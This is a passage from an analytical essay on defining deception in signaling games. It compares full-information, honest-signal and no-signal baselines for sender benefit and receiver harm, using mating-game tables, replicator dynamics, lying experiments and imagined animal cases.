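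The theorems also do not help separate deception from mistakes. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal definition includes neither a purpose nor a gain for the sender. In his basic model, the sender always knows the true state, so she cannot mistake a branch for a snake. She could still send the wrong message by accident, and it would count as deceptive if another message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Sobel defines a bluff partly by the sender's payoff, but deception under his definition need not be a bluff. His definition may show that a harm clause is unnecessary, but it gives no reason to drop the sender-benefit condition, whose main purpose is to exclude accidents.

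In Sobel's model, the receiver's payoff depends on the state and the players' actions, but never directly on the message. Without this assumption, an insulting message could be damaging even if it were true and changed no decision. The assumption also excludes any comfort a message gives. Sobel mentions a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain. If the patient would make the same decisions either way, the patient's payoff in the model is the same, because it doesn't include the relief the doctor wanted to provide. When receivers care about what they hear as well as what they do, a message can mislead them, leave their decisions no better and still raise their payoff.

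## What the sender's payoff should be compared with

A condition that the sender must gain is incomplete unless it specifies what the sender's payoff is compared with. The choice hardly matters when a drongo scares a meerkat off its food with a false alarm, because the drongo would have gone without the food if the meerkat had known that no predator was near, if the drongo had kept quiet, or if drongos never gave alarm calls. In games with more signals and acts, whether the sender gains depends on which comparison is used.

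### Three baselines

Suppose the sender sends M in state S. As before, u is her payoff, R(M) is the receiver's act after M, and B(S) is his best act in S. Her actual payoff is u(S, R(M)), and she gains if this is higher than:

- u(S, B(S)), on the full-information baseline, which is her payoff if the receiver had known the state;
- u(S, R(H)), on the honest-signal baseline, where H is whichever of her available signals gives the receiver the most accurate probabilities;
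- u(S, A\*), on the no-signal baseline, where A\* is the receiver's best act given only the prior probabilities.

Skyrms uses the full-information baseline, and McWhirter adopts it. Shea and colleagues use a version of the no-signal baseline to work out what signals mean, but they average the sender's payoff from A\* over all states. Her payoff from A\* in the actual state is the better comparison here, because the question is why she sends M in that state.

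Fallis and Lewis argue against Skyrms's baseline with two more games. Both are variations on the mating story in which the states are equally likely and sending a signal does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

### A gain over the truth but not over silence

Game 2 has only terrestrial females (S1) and amphibious females (S2). The female's payoff comes first.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (dry land) | 12, 10 | 4, 0 |
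| A2 (water) | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| A3 (beach) | 12, 6 | 12, 6 |

The male does best on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one. On the beach, his payoff is always 6. An amphibious female does best on the beach and worst in the water.

In Signaling System 2.1, a terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 with probability 1/4. An amphibious female sends M1 with probability 3/8, M2 with probability 3/8 and M3 with probability 1/4. The middle columns of the next table give the male's expected payoffs.

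| Signal | Probabilities of S1, S2 | A1 | A2 | A3 | Best response | Female's payoff in S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6 | A1 | 4 |
| M2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A2 | 0 |
| M3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | A3 | 12 |

When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Because there are only two states, this misleads the male on any measure of accuracy. He takes her to dry land, where she gets 4 and he gets 0.

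If the receiver had known the sender's type, he would have taken her to the water, and she would have got 0. M2, her most accurate signal, would have had the same result. (By Fallis and Lewis's own figures, M2 makes S2 certain, although they say at one point that no signal in this system does.) Without a signal, he would have taken her to the beach, and she would have got 12. She could also have got 12 by sending M3, which gives him no information about her type because both types send it equally often.

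Skyrms's definition counts M1 as deceptive here, since the female gets 4 instead of 0 and the male gets 0 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis object that his baseline explains only why she sends M1 rather than M2, not why she sends M1 at all when M3 would give her three times the payoff without misleading anyone. Sending M1 might just be a habit the females happen to have, with nothing sustaining it.

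### A gain over silence but not over the truth

Game 3 brings back the purely aquatic females (S3).

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (dry land) | 10, 10 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A2 (water) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A3 (beach) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

Every female would like the male to know her type, because both would then get 10. But the females have only two signals, perhaps because they have not yet had time to develop a third.

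In Signaling System 3.2, terrestrial females always send M1 and aquatic females always send M2. Amphibious females send M1 with probability 2/7 and M2 with probability 5/7.

| What the male receives | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | Best response | Female's payoff in S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | A3 | 2 |
| M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 2 | A1 | 5 |
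| M2 | 0, 5/12, 7/12 | 0 | 4.2 | 6.7 | A3 | 2 |

An amphibious female who sends M1 produces the same misleading shift in probabilities as in System 1.2. The male takes her to dry land, where she gets 5 and he gets nothing. If he had known her type, she would have got 10 in the water. If she had sent M2, or if he had received no signal, he would have gone to the beach and she would have got only 2.

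M2 is her honest signal only in the sense that it is more accurate than M1. Under the Brier rule, where lower is better, M2 scores 0.68 and M1 scores 1.21, but the prior probabilities score 0.67. By this measure, even her most accurate signal leaves the male very slightly worse informed than silence would.

Skyrms's definition does not count M1 as deceptive here, because the sender gets a lower payoff than she would if the male knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis think M1 is plainly deceptive, because it misleads him and gives her a higher payoff than any other signal she could send. They conclude that Skyrms's baseline makes the definition both too broad and too narrow.

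People who would rather be known for what they are sometimes still deceive. An innocent suspect who cannot prove her innocence, for example, may invent an alibi. She would do at least as well if the police knew everything, but she still means the false alibi to deceive them, and it does if they believe it. This example counts against a reply that a defender of Skyrms might make, that a female who would rather be known for what she is has no motive to deceive.

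The next table compares these two signals with the misleading signal in System 1.2 of the original mating game. In all three cases, an amphibious female sends M1.

| System | Her payoff | With full information | With the honest signal | With no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 2 (gain) | 10 (no difference) | 2 (gain) |
| 2.1 | 4 | 0 (gain) | 0 (gain) | 12 (loss) |
| 3.2 | 5 | 10 (loss) | 2 (gain) | 2 (gain) |

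Each baseline finds a gain in two of the three systems, and it is a different two each time.

### Which comparison excludes accidents?

The sender-benefit condition is meant to separate deception from accidents, so a good baseline should help explain why the sender sends the misleading signal. None of the three baselines can do this from a single occasion, because a mistake can also happen to benefit the sender, so the gain has to be one that senders get regularly.

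Even a regular gain over the full-information baseline may not explain the signal, because the sender often cannot make the receiver certain of the truth. In Game 3, an amphibious female cannot get the payoff of 10 that she would have with full information, so that payoff is irrelevant to her choice between M1 and M2. Comparing her payoff with this baseline shows whether she is better off with the receiver ignorant. This is useful for finding conflicts of interest, but a conflict of interest does not explain why a sender uses a particular signal.

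The honest-signal baseline uses an option that the sender has, and it explains why she misleads the receiver instead of informing him as well as she can. But she may have other options, and in Game 2 the one that matters is M3. Compared with this baseline, the sender also does not gain in System 1.2, which Fallis and Lewis regard as one of their two clear examples of deception. And if the most accurate signal depends on which measure of accuracy is used, whether the sender gains may depend on it too.

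The no-signal baseline gives the same classifications as Fallis and Lewis for all three systems, though they do not propose it as a definition. It has a different weakness, because it measures the benefit of signaling rather than of misleading. In System 1.2, an amphibious female who sends M2 informs the male correctly on balance. She still gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get without a signal, which is the same gain as when the sender misleads him.

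A sender also cannot always return to a world without signals. Shea and colleagues point to work by Bergstrom and Lachmann on the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which an individual that may be needy can send a costly signal of need to a potential donor. At some equilibria, the signals are perfectly informative, but both players are worse off than if the donor ignored signals. Senders keep signaling because a needy individual that stopped would appear not to need help. These signals are honest, but they show that a signal can persist without any gain over the no-signal baseline. For costly signals, Shea and colleagues suggest comparing the equilibrium with nearby situations in which both players do worse, but they do not work this out.

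One could combine the comparisons and require that the misleading signal give the sender a higher payoff than every other available signal. Game 3 passes this test, and Game 2 fails it because of M3. System 1.2 also fails, because M2 gives the sender the same payoff as M1. System 1.2 would pass if ties were allowed, but then the sender would no longer have to gain anything by misleading.

### Signals that become more common

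Fallis and Lewis ask whether the sender benefits in a way that reinforces the signal. One way to find out is to see whether the signal becomes more common over time. They do not choose among the three baselines.

A standard model of this process is the replicator dynamics. Let x be how often senders send M in state S. Then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of M in S − average payoff in S)

The average covers all the signals senders use in that state, weighted by how often they use each one. A signal becomes more common if its payoff is above this average and rarer if its payoff is below it. Skyrms's urns of colored balls work in much the same way.

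In System 2.1, the average payoff of an amphibious female is

3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5

M1 pays 4, so it becomes rarer. In System 3.2, the average is

2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2 = 2.9

M1 gives the sender a payoff of 5, so it becomes more common. This is the main reason Fallis and Lewis count M1 as deceptive in System 3.2 but say it may be an accident in System 2.1.

This test has the advantage of comparing a signal with what other senders actually do, but its result therefore depends on how common the other signals are. Suppose that in Game 2 both types of female send M3 only a tenth of the time and keep M1 and M2 in the same proportion to each other. An amphibious female then sends M1 and M2 with probability 9/20 each. M1 still lowers the probability of the true state to 1/3, the male responds to each signal as before, and all three baselines are unchanged. But the average payoff falls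 to 3, so M1's payoff is now above average and M1 becomes more common. The result changes when the frequency of M3 crosses one fifth.

The test also gives only the immediate direction of change. In System 2.1, an amphibious female who sends M3 gets a payoff of 12 because the male responds by going to the beach. If amphibious females came to send M3 more than 3/8 of the time while terrestrial females still sent it 1/4 of the time, the male would do better to respond by going to the water. An amphibious female would then get nothing from M3, and M1 would be her best signal.

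### Reinforcing a whole strategy

Selection might also favor a misleading signal as part of a larger strategy. Fallis and Lewis think it makes sense to look at whole strategies because a signal carries information only as part of one. Birch also focuses on strategies, but because behavioral ecologists mainly try to explain strategies, not single actions.

The next table gives the average payoffs of several strategies, assuming that the male makes his best response to each.

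| Female's strategy | Her average payoff in each state | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| System 2.1 | 12, 4.5 | 8.3 |
| System 2.2: M1 in S1, M2 in S2 | 12, 0 | 6 |
| System 2.3: the same signal in both states | 12, 12 | 12 |
| System 3.1: M1 in S1, M2 in S2 and S3 | 10, 2, 10 | 7.3 |
| System 3.2 | 10, 2.9, 10 | 7.6 |
| System 3.3: M1 in S1 and S2, M2 in S3 | 10, 5, 10 | 8.3 |

Whether the females benefit from the strategy in System 2.1 depends on what they did before. If they had always revealed their type, as in System 2.2, changing to System 2.1 would raise their average payoff from 6 to 8.3. M1 could then be deceptive, because the females would have benefited from the change. But if they had always sent the same signal, as in System 2.3, changing to System 2.1 would lower their average payoff from 12 to 8.3.

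Whether a single signal benefits its sender also depends on the past. In System 2.2, the male trusts M1 completely, so the first amphibious female to send it gets 4 instead of 0, and selection favors her. In System 2.3, she already gets 12 and has nothing to gain. Two populations could therefore send the same signals equally often, with the same effects on the males, but the sender's gain would explain the misleading signals in only one of them.

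In Game 3, the past is easier to reconstruct. Suppose the females start with System 3.1, in which amphibious and aquatic females both send M2. M1 would pay an amphibious female 5 instead of 2, so she starts to send it sometimes, and the population passes through System 3.2. The females' average rises from 7.3 to 7.6 on the way. M1 keeps spreading until amphibious females always send it, as in System 3.3. (Dry land is then only one of the male's two best responses, because he would do equally well in the water.)

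M1 misleads the male along only part of this path. Once amphibious females send it more than half the time, it raises the probability of the true state, and in System 3.3 it only rules out the aquatic state. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 5 from it throughout, because the male goes to dry land whether M1 misleads him or just leaves him uncertain. The growth of M1 explains why her sending it in System 3.2 is no accident, but it does not show that selection favors misleading him as such.

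Comparing whole strategies makes it even harder to identify what the misleading signal contributes. In System 2.1, an amphibious female averages 4.5 instead of the 0 she would get by revealing her type. Of that 4.5, 1.5 comes from M1 and 3 comes from M3, which misleads nobody. Even if she never sent M1 when amphibious, but sent M2 three quarters of the time and M3 otherwise, she would do better than if she always revealed her type.

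The reverse can also happen, as Fallis and Lewis show with another strategy for Game 2. Terrestrial females send M1 with probability 4/5 and M2 with probability 1/5, and amphibious females send each with probability 1/2. The male responds to M1 with dry land and to M2 with water. Skyrms's definition counts M1 from an amphibious female as deceptive, since she gets 4 instead of 0. But the strategy averages 5.8, less than the 6 that females would get by always revealing their type. Fallis and Lewis find this strange. The loss comes from terrestrial females who send M2, since they end up in the water and get 0. Amphibious females still get 4 from M1, against their average of 2 across both signals, so M1 would become more common.

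### Belonging to an equilibrium

An equilibrium also explains why a strategy persists, even if selection is not making any of its signals more common, because no sender could do better by changing her strategy. Fallis and Lewis rely on this explanation for System 1.2. Systems 2.1 and 3.2 are not equilibria, because an amphibious female would do better to send M3 more often in System 2.1 and to send M1 every time in System 3.2.

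Under the replicator dynamics, a signal spreads when its payoff is above the average for the state in which it is sent, but no signal used at an equilibrium has an above-average payoff. If a sender uses two signals in the same state at an equilibrium, their payoffs must be equal, since otherwise she would do better by sending only the one with the higher payoff. Both payoffs therefore equal the average for that state. If she uses only one signal there, its payoff is the average. So a definition that required the misleading signal to have an above-average payoff would rule out deception at every equilibrium.

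The display game of Shea and colleagues is an example. When a low-quality male displays, females accept him half the time, so his average payoff, after the cost of displaying, is

1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 = 1

He would also get 1 by not displaying, which is the honest signal in his case. He would get 1 if females knew his quality or if there were no displays, because they would refuse him. So displaying gains him nothing on average, whichever of the three baselines is used. Shea and colleagues still count him as deceiving a female who accepts him, because he gets 1.5 on that occasion. Anyone who requires an average benefit would have to say that he never deceives, or else accept the equilibrium itself as the explanation for his display.

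Requiring an equilibrium instead would exclude System 3.2 and any deception that is just beginning to spread. Fallis and Lewis reject that requirement, citing Skyrms's remark that deception is one of the forces that push a system toward equilibrium.

### What remains undefined

The three explanations give the following results for the misleading signals.

| System | Payoff of M1 against the average in S2 | Is the whole strategy an improvement? | Equilibrium? |
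|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 against 10 | Yes, over always revealing the type (10 against 4.7) | Yes |
| 2.1 | 4 against 4.5 | Over always revealing the type, but not over silence | No |
| 3.2 | 5 against 2.9 | Yes, over System 3.1 | No |

Fallis and Lewis accept any of these as a possible reason why a misleading signal is no accident. They acknowledge that a sender can benefit in one way but not another. They don't give necessary and sufficient conditions for deception, and claim only that one can often recognize clear cases without them. They concede that System 2.1 is a single counterexample and that Skyrms's baseline may give the right answer most of the time. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, their later paper on mimicry, is about how a signal misleads rather than how the sender benefits.

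Their games also represent only one kind of accident, in which a sender has a habit of signaling that no benefit sustains. The sender always observes the true state, so an amphibious female who sends M1 has not mistaken herself for a terrestrial one. For Birch, an inherited tendency to send M1 three eighths of the time when amphibious would be part of a strategy, not an accident. But M1 could be deceptive only if the male's response helped to explain why selection had maintained that strategy.

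Artiga and Paternotte see it as an advantage of their functional definition that nobody has to say which combination of payoffs led selection to favor a deceptive trait. This avoids the choice of a baseline, but only because the trait's history already provides one. Selection favored the trait over whatever alternatives were present at the time, whether honest signals, silence or other misleading signals. For a real species, a biologist can try to find out what those alternatives were. Game 2 has payoffs but no history, and the payoffs alone do not determine whether a female who sends M1 in System 2.1 is a deceiver.

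## Whether deception can cost the sender

People sometimes harm their own interests by lying to help someone else. If such a lie deceives, a definition that requires the sender to benefit leaves out some deception, whichever baseline one uses to measure benefit.

Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, classify lies by who gains and who loses. The table gives their terms in parentheses.

| | Receiver gains | Receiver loses |
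|---|---|---|
| Sender gains | Mutually beneficial (Pareto white lie) | Selfish (selfish black lie) |
| Sender loses | Altruistic (altruistic white lie) | Spiteful (spiteful black lie) |

Economists use "Pareto" for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Artiga and Paternotte use the same four categories for animals, but call the mutually beneficial kind "mutualistic". Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, add neutral lies, which affect only one of the two people.

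Skyrms's definition allows only selfish deception, which benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis drop the harm condition, so their definition also allows deception that benefits both. Both definitions still require the sender to benefit. They therefore exclude altruistic deception, which harms the sender and benefits the receiver, and spiteful deception, which harms both, unless the sender's loss also counts as a gain in some way.

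Human examples of altruistic deception are easy to find. Artiga and Paternotte mention the film *Love Me No More*, in which a terminally ill man hides his condition and gives up the affection of his family and friends by behaving obnoxiously, so that they will suffer less when he dies. Their example of a spiteful lie is less convincing. Someone who spreads a damaging false rumor risks a reputation as a gossip but may never get one, and people who spread rumors often hope to gain from it.

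### Paying a dollar to lie

Erat and Gneezy tested whether people would tell altruistic lies for real money. The experimenter rolled a die and told only the sender the result. The sender then sent the receiver a message of the form "The number rolled was X", with any number from 1 to 6. The receiver, who knew nothing else about the roll, chose a number. If the receiver chose the number rolled, both players got $20. Otherwise, their payoffs depended on the condition. The sender knew all the payoffs and knew that the receiver did not. The experimenters paid one participant in twenty.

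| Kind of lie | Sender's payoff if the receiver chooses wrongly | Receiver's payoff if he chooses wrongly | Number of senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually beneficial | $30 | $30 | 102 |
| Mutually beneficial, with a small gain for the sender | $21 | $30 | 101 |
| Altruistic | $19 | $30 | 101 |
| Selfish, at no cost to the receiver | $30 | $20 | 109 |
| Selfish | $21 | $15 | 104 |

When a successful lie gave both players an extra $10, 65 percent of senders lied. When it cost the sender $1 and gave the receiver an extra $10, about a third did.

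A sender whose altruistic lie succeeds gains on none of the three baselines. She gets $19. She would have got $20 if the receiver had known the roll and chosen that number, or if she had told him the truth and he had believed her. Without a message, he would have had to guess, and her payoff would have averaged about $19.17. (If he had known the payoffs as well as the roll, he would have chosen a wrong number on purpose, and she would have got the same $19.)

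However, one cannot simply count the lies as attempts to deceive. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the first condition in euros with 106 senders and asked them what they expected. Only 32 told the truth, and 24 of them thought the receiver would choose a different number from the one they had sent. Of those 24, 19 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. These 19 apparently told the truth because they expected it to lead the receiver to a wrong number.

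The same problem could inflate the number of altruistic lies. A selfish sender in the altruistic condition wants the receiver to choose the right number, because she then keeps her extra dollar. Suppose she thinks he will follow her message with probability f and otherwise pick one of the other five numbers at random. He then picks the right number with probability f if she tells the truth and (1 − f) ÷ 5 if she lies, so lying is the selfish choice when f is below 1/6. More than half of Vanberg's senders expected the receiver not to follow their message, so some who appeared to give up a dollar may have been trying to keep it. Vanberg (2015) notes in an earlier version of the article that most receivers in the original experiment did follow the message, so most of the lies probably had the altruistic result whatever the motive.

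Later experiments also found altruistic lies, though fewer of them. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) combined 2,940 decisions from 20 experimental conditions in which a lie would cost the sender and help someone else. On average, 76 percent of men and 83 percent of women told the truth, so roughly a fifth lied. Some experimenters use a version of the task in which the receiver makes no choice and the payoffs depend only on whether the sender lies. This removes the problem of what senders expect the receiver to do. But because the lie cannot change what anyone does, this version can show only that people will pay to say something false, not that they will pay to mislead someone.

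Capraro's data included no spiteful lies. In *Deception and reciprocity*, Alempaki, Doğan and Saccardo (2018) studied them as a form of retaliation. One player divided some money, and the other could then tell a lie that hurt the first player. The liar gained from this in some cases and also lost in others. The less the second player had received, the more likely that player was to lie.

### Three imagined animals

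Artiga and Paternotte could not find a real case of mutualistic, altruistic or spiteful deception in animals, so they imagined one of each. (Birch later proposed the purr call of the pied babbler, but he isn't sure that it costs the caller anything.)

Their mutualistic case is based on *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, a parasitic fluke that makes its ant host climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to swallow it. They imagine organisms that instead find dead ants and move them to where cows will eat them. Inside the cow, the organisms multiply, help it digest its food, and eventually leave, so the cow is better off even though the ant itself was worthless to it.

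This case isn't a counterexample to the sender-benefit condition, because the organisms clearly benefit. It is also doubtful that they deceive the cow. A cow that swallows an ant along with some grass need not have any false information. The case involves deception only if the cow notices the ant and takes it for something worth eating.

In the altruistic case, a mutation lets some monkeys or birds in a group detect an elusive predator. They warn the others with an alarm call that the species already uses for a different predator. The others flee in a way that suits that different predator and is not ideal for the elusive one, but is still better than anything else they might do. The call also makes the caller easier for the elusive predator to find.

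One objection is that the call has acquired a broader meaning, "one of the two predators is near", and is therefore true. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the way the animals flee is not adapted to the new predator, which makes this reading less plausible. Their reply is strongest when the new use of the call is recent. If generations of animals survive the new predator by fleeing this way, those escapes also help explain why the animals respond to the call. Birch's definition would then no longer count the call as deceptive, because it requires the response to exist for the sake of some other situation.

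The spiteful case involves red fire ants, whose workers sometimes kill queens that lack a gene the workers carry. Artiga and Paternotte imagine ants that get other workers to kill such a queen by marking her with a pheromone that normally indicates an intruder. Producing the pheromone is dangerous because it might leak onto the ant that carries it. The deceived workers also lose, since they kill a queen related to them.

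Artiga and Paternotte leave open whether any of these arrangements could last at equilibrium. They think it is enough that such deception is possible, because a definition that requires benefit and harm implies that it is impossible. Birch, however, thinks a definition should allow for altruistic deception only if real animals practice it or plausibly could. By his standard, the alarm call is a much better example than the pheromone, since animals do give alarm calls that put them at risk.

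### A gain for the sender's genes

Fallis and Lewis reply that in these imagined cases the sender's genes benefit even though the sender itself does not. Artiga and Paternotte themselves say that the altruistic alarm call could evolve if it saved enough of the caller's relatives. Fallis and Lewis count this genetic benefit as a benefit to the sender, and say that Skyrms also intended "benefit" to cover such cases.

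Their reply depends on the distinction between classical and inclusive fitness. An animal's classical fitness is its own success in surviving and reproducing. Its inclusive fitness also counts its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely they are related to it. A trait that lowers an animal's classical fitness can still spread because it helps relatives that carry the same genes, a process biologists call kin selection.

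For example, suppose an alarm call lowers the caller's expected number of offspring by 0.2 and raises that of each of four full siblings by 0.3. The caller's classical fitness falls by 0.2. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the effect on her inclusive fitness is

4 × 1/2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4

The call is altruistic in the biologist's sense because it lowers the caller's classical fitness, but natural selection can favor it because it raises her inclusive fitness.

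This is why, as Birch points out, a sender-benefit condition makes altruistic deception a contradiction on the first measure but not on the second.

In this example, the siblings' extra offspring depend on both the caller's warning and the siblings' decision to flee, so crediting all of them to both the caller and the siblings would count the same benefit twice. One therefore cannot simply relabel the payoffs in an existing game as inclusive fitness.

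### Does the reply save the condition?

The reply fits Fallis and Lewis's reason for requiring that the sender benefit, since a gain in inclusive fitness explains an altruistic signal just as a stolen meal explains a selfish one. If the benefit matters because it explains the signal, they have no reason to count only the sender's own offspring.

But the condition is then much less informative about the sender. A false call that loses the caller 0.2 offspring and gains its only listener 0.6 raises the caller's inclusive fitness by 0.1 if the listener is a full sibling. If the listener is a first cousin (relatedness 1/8), the call lowers it by 0.125. Applied to each call separately, the condition implies that the caller deceives her sibling but not her cousin, even if both believe the call and flee for the same reason.

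One can avoid this by asking whether such calls benefit the caller's genes on average. This suits Fallis and Lewis, who want a benefit that reinforces the signal. But requiring that misleading the receiver benefit the sender's genes on average is nearly the same as requiring that selection favor the signal because it misleads. Artiga and Paternotte, as well as Birch, already have conditions of this kind, and they don't call them benefits to the sender.

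The condition still excludes mistakes and harmful habits that selection is eliminating, but it may exclude too much. Birch allows for strategies that animals learn from one another. A false call could save young animals that later use the same call, so the call could spread by learning even if the young were unrelated to the original callers. That would explain why the callers mislead, but not through a benefit to them or their genes.

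### Lies to strangers

Kin selection does not account for the participants who paid a dollar to give a stranger ten. Fallis and Lewis concede in a note that their framework may not capture intentional human deception that does not benefit the sender in any way. They add that people usually mislead others because they gain from it, so the condition that the sender benefits holds for the vast majority of human deception.

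This concession is larger than it appears, because Fallis and Lewis present their view as a generalization of the traditional definition. That definition requires an intention but no benefit, so it covers the dying man in the film, and a generalization of it should too. Fallis and Lewis also reject the receiver-harm condition partly because it excludes white lies, but a sender-benefit condition excludes white lies that leave the liar worse off.

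The altruistic liar may get satisfaction from helping, or may prefer losing a dollar to seeing the other person miss out on ten. If either counts as a benefit, then people benefit from almost everything they do intentionally. The benefit condition would then be met because the lie was intentional, so it would be simpler to require intention instead.

A general tendency to tell kind lies more plausibly benefits people in the long run, for example by making others like them. This might explain why people have the tendency, but a particular lie could still be deceptive if it went against everything the liar usually did. The benefit of being liked also doesn't fit the dying man's lie, which works by making people like him less.

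### Intention, strategy or function

Payoffs also cannot be used to distinguish an altruistic lie from a writing mistake. If a sender in Erat and Gneezy's altruistic condition means to write 2 but writes 5, and the receiver believes her, she loses $1 and he gains $10, exactly as if she had lied. Her intention determines whether the message is deceptive or a mistake.

Requiring an intention gives the right answer here, whether the lie helps or hurts the sender, but it still excludes fireflies.

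Birch instead requires that the signal be part of a strategy. This covers fireflies and would also cover signals that reduce the sender's own fitness, including spiteful ones, provided that selection maintains them. It excludes an isolated lie that belongs to no inherited or learned pattern. Birch can accept this, because he thinks one-off signals are of no particular interest to behavioral ecologists. But we cannot use his definition to decide whether the sender who wrote 5 was deceiving anyone.

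Artiga and Paternotte's appeal to function covers both the firefly and the isolated lie, because they allow a function to come from either natural selection or an intention. They cite the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, whose theory of self-deception also uses functions but holds that something can have a function only if it reproduces an earlier item. If Smith is right, an intention on a single occasion is not enough to create a function, and their definition does not cover the isolated lie. A defender of the sender-benefit condition could also cover both cases by requiring either a benefit or an intention, although this would look more like a list than a single idea.

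Requiring a benefit to the sender still has an advantage when an animal learns a signal for itself. Yeroen, the chimpanzee who limped only when his rival was around, may have intended to mislead him, or he may just have learned that he was left alone when he limped. In that case, the limp would come from neither intention nor natural selection, the two sources of function that Artiga and Paternotte name, and it would be part of a strategy in Birch's sense only if other chimpanzees could acquire it from him. Fallis and Lewis could say that he kept limping because it benefited him. Artiga and Paternotte could say much the same if they added learning to their sources of function, since what the limp did for Yeroen would explain why he kept doing it.

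## What the receiver's payoff should be compared with

A definition that requires the receiver to lose also needs a baseline, and the options are the same as for the sender: full information, the honest signal and no signal. The sender can gain or lose relative to any of these, but the receiver can lose and never gain relative to full information.

### The full-information ceiling

As before, v is the receiver's payoff, R(M) is his act after signal M, and B(S) is the act that is best for him in state S. By the definition of "best",

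v(S, B(S)) ≥ v(S, A) for every available act A

A receiver who knows that the state is S and makes his best response will choose B(S) or an act that is just as good. Whatever he does after M is also one of the available acts, so

v(S, R(M)) ≤ v(S, B(S))

A signal can therefore give the receiver at most the payoff he would get with full information, and any signal that leads him to a less than ideal act counts as harming him.

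Comparing the receiver's payoff with what it would get if it knew the true state makes harm very easy to find. Suppose an honest and well-calibrated forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and you take an umbrella. If the day stays dry, you would have been better off knowing that and leaving the umbrella at home, so by this standard the forecast harmed you. Even a signal that carries no information can do harm in this sense. In System 2.3, where both kinds of female always send the same signal, the male goes to the beach and gets 6, as he would have without the signal. He could have got 10 if he had known her type, so he counts as harmed every time.

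Comparing the receiver's payoff with the ceiling also rules out deception that benefits him, but only because no signal, not even a true and complete one, can raise his payoff above the ceiling. This comparison therefore cannot support the claim that deceivers always harm their victims.

### One misleading report, three results

The three baselines can give three different results for the same signal, as this invented game shows. A patient has one of three equally common illnesses (S1, S2 and S3). A doctor, the receiver, reads a laboratory's report and then chooses one of three drugs. The numbers are the doctor's payoffs, which depend only on how much the drug helps the patient.

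| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Drug B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Drug C | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Drug A works well for the first two illnesses, drug B is ideal for the second, and drug C is ideal for the third and gives some relief for the others. The laboratory uses the sender's strategy from System 1.2. It sends M1 with probability 7/9 in S1 and 2/9 in S2, reverses these probabilities for M2, and always sends M3 in S3. The middle columns show the doctor's expected payoffs.

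| What the doctor receives | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6 | C |
| M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 8 | 2.2 | 4 | A |
| M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | 8 | 7.8 | 4 | A |
| M3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | C |

Suppose the patient has the second illness and the laboratory sends M1, which misleads the doctor. He prescribes drug A and gets a payoff of 8. If he had known the illness, he would have prescribed drug B and got 10. If the laboratory had sent M2, its most accurate report for this patient, he would still have prescribed drug A and got 8. With no report, he would have prescribed drug C and got 4. So, depending on the baseline, M1 left him 2 worse off, equally well off or 4 better off.

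The results differ because M1 does two things at once. It correctly rules out the third illness, which moves the doctor from drug C to drug A and is worth 4. It also makes him favor the wrong one of the remaining two illnesses, which has no effect because drug A treats both equally well. The no-signal baseline gives M1 credit for ruling out the third illness. The honest-signal baseline does not, because M2 rules it out too. The full-information baseline blames M1 for the missing 2, although no report that the laboratory has would have provided it. (For the same reason, M1 is not damaging in Sobel's sense.)

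Now suppose the patient has the first illness and the laboratory sends M2. The doctor again gives the true illness a probability of 2/9 and the wrong one 7/9. But drug A is ideal for the first illness, so he loses nothing on any of the three baselines. A definition that requires harm measured against full information could count the earlier report as deceptive but not this one, although both mislead him equally.

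The next table compares the doctor's game with the three systems of Fallis and Lewis. In each row, the sender sends M1 in S2 and misleads the receiver.

| Game | Receiver's payoff | With full information | With the honest signal | With no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1.2 | 8 | 10 (loss) | 8 (no difference) | 10 (loss) |
| System 2.1 | 0 | 10 (loss) | 10 (loss) | 6 (loss) |
| System 3.2 | 0 | 10 (loss) | 2 (loss) | 2 (loss) |
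| Doctor's game | 8 | 10 (loss) | 8 (no difference) | 4 (gain) |

The choice of baseline doesn't affect whether the receiver loses in Systems 2.1 and 3.2, where the male responds to M1 by going to dry land with a female who cannot mate successfully with him there. It matters in the other two games because the receiver has a good compromise, the beach or drug A, which protects him from the consequences of his error. Of the three baselines, the honest-signal baseline best isolates what the receiver loses because the sender misled him instead of informing him. But requiring the receiver to lose relative to that baseline would exclude System 1.2, as would requiring the sender to gain relative to it.

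### Acting without a signal

Shea and colleagues use the receiver's average payoff without a signal as their baseline, but this average can differ a good deal from what he would have got in the state he is actually in.

In Game 1, a male who receives no signals always goes to the water and averages 6.7. An amphibious female who sends M1 leads him to the beach, where he gets 8 instead of the 10 he would have got in the water. The 8 is higher than his average without signals only because that average includes terrestrial females, with whom he gets nothing in the water.

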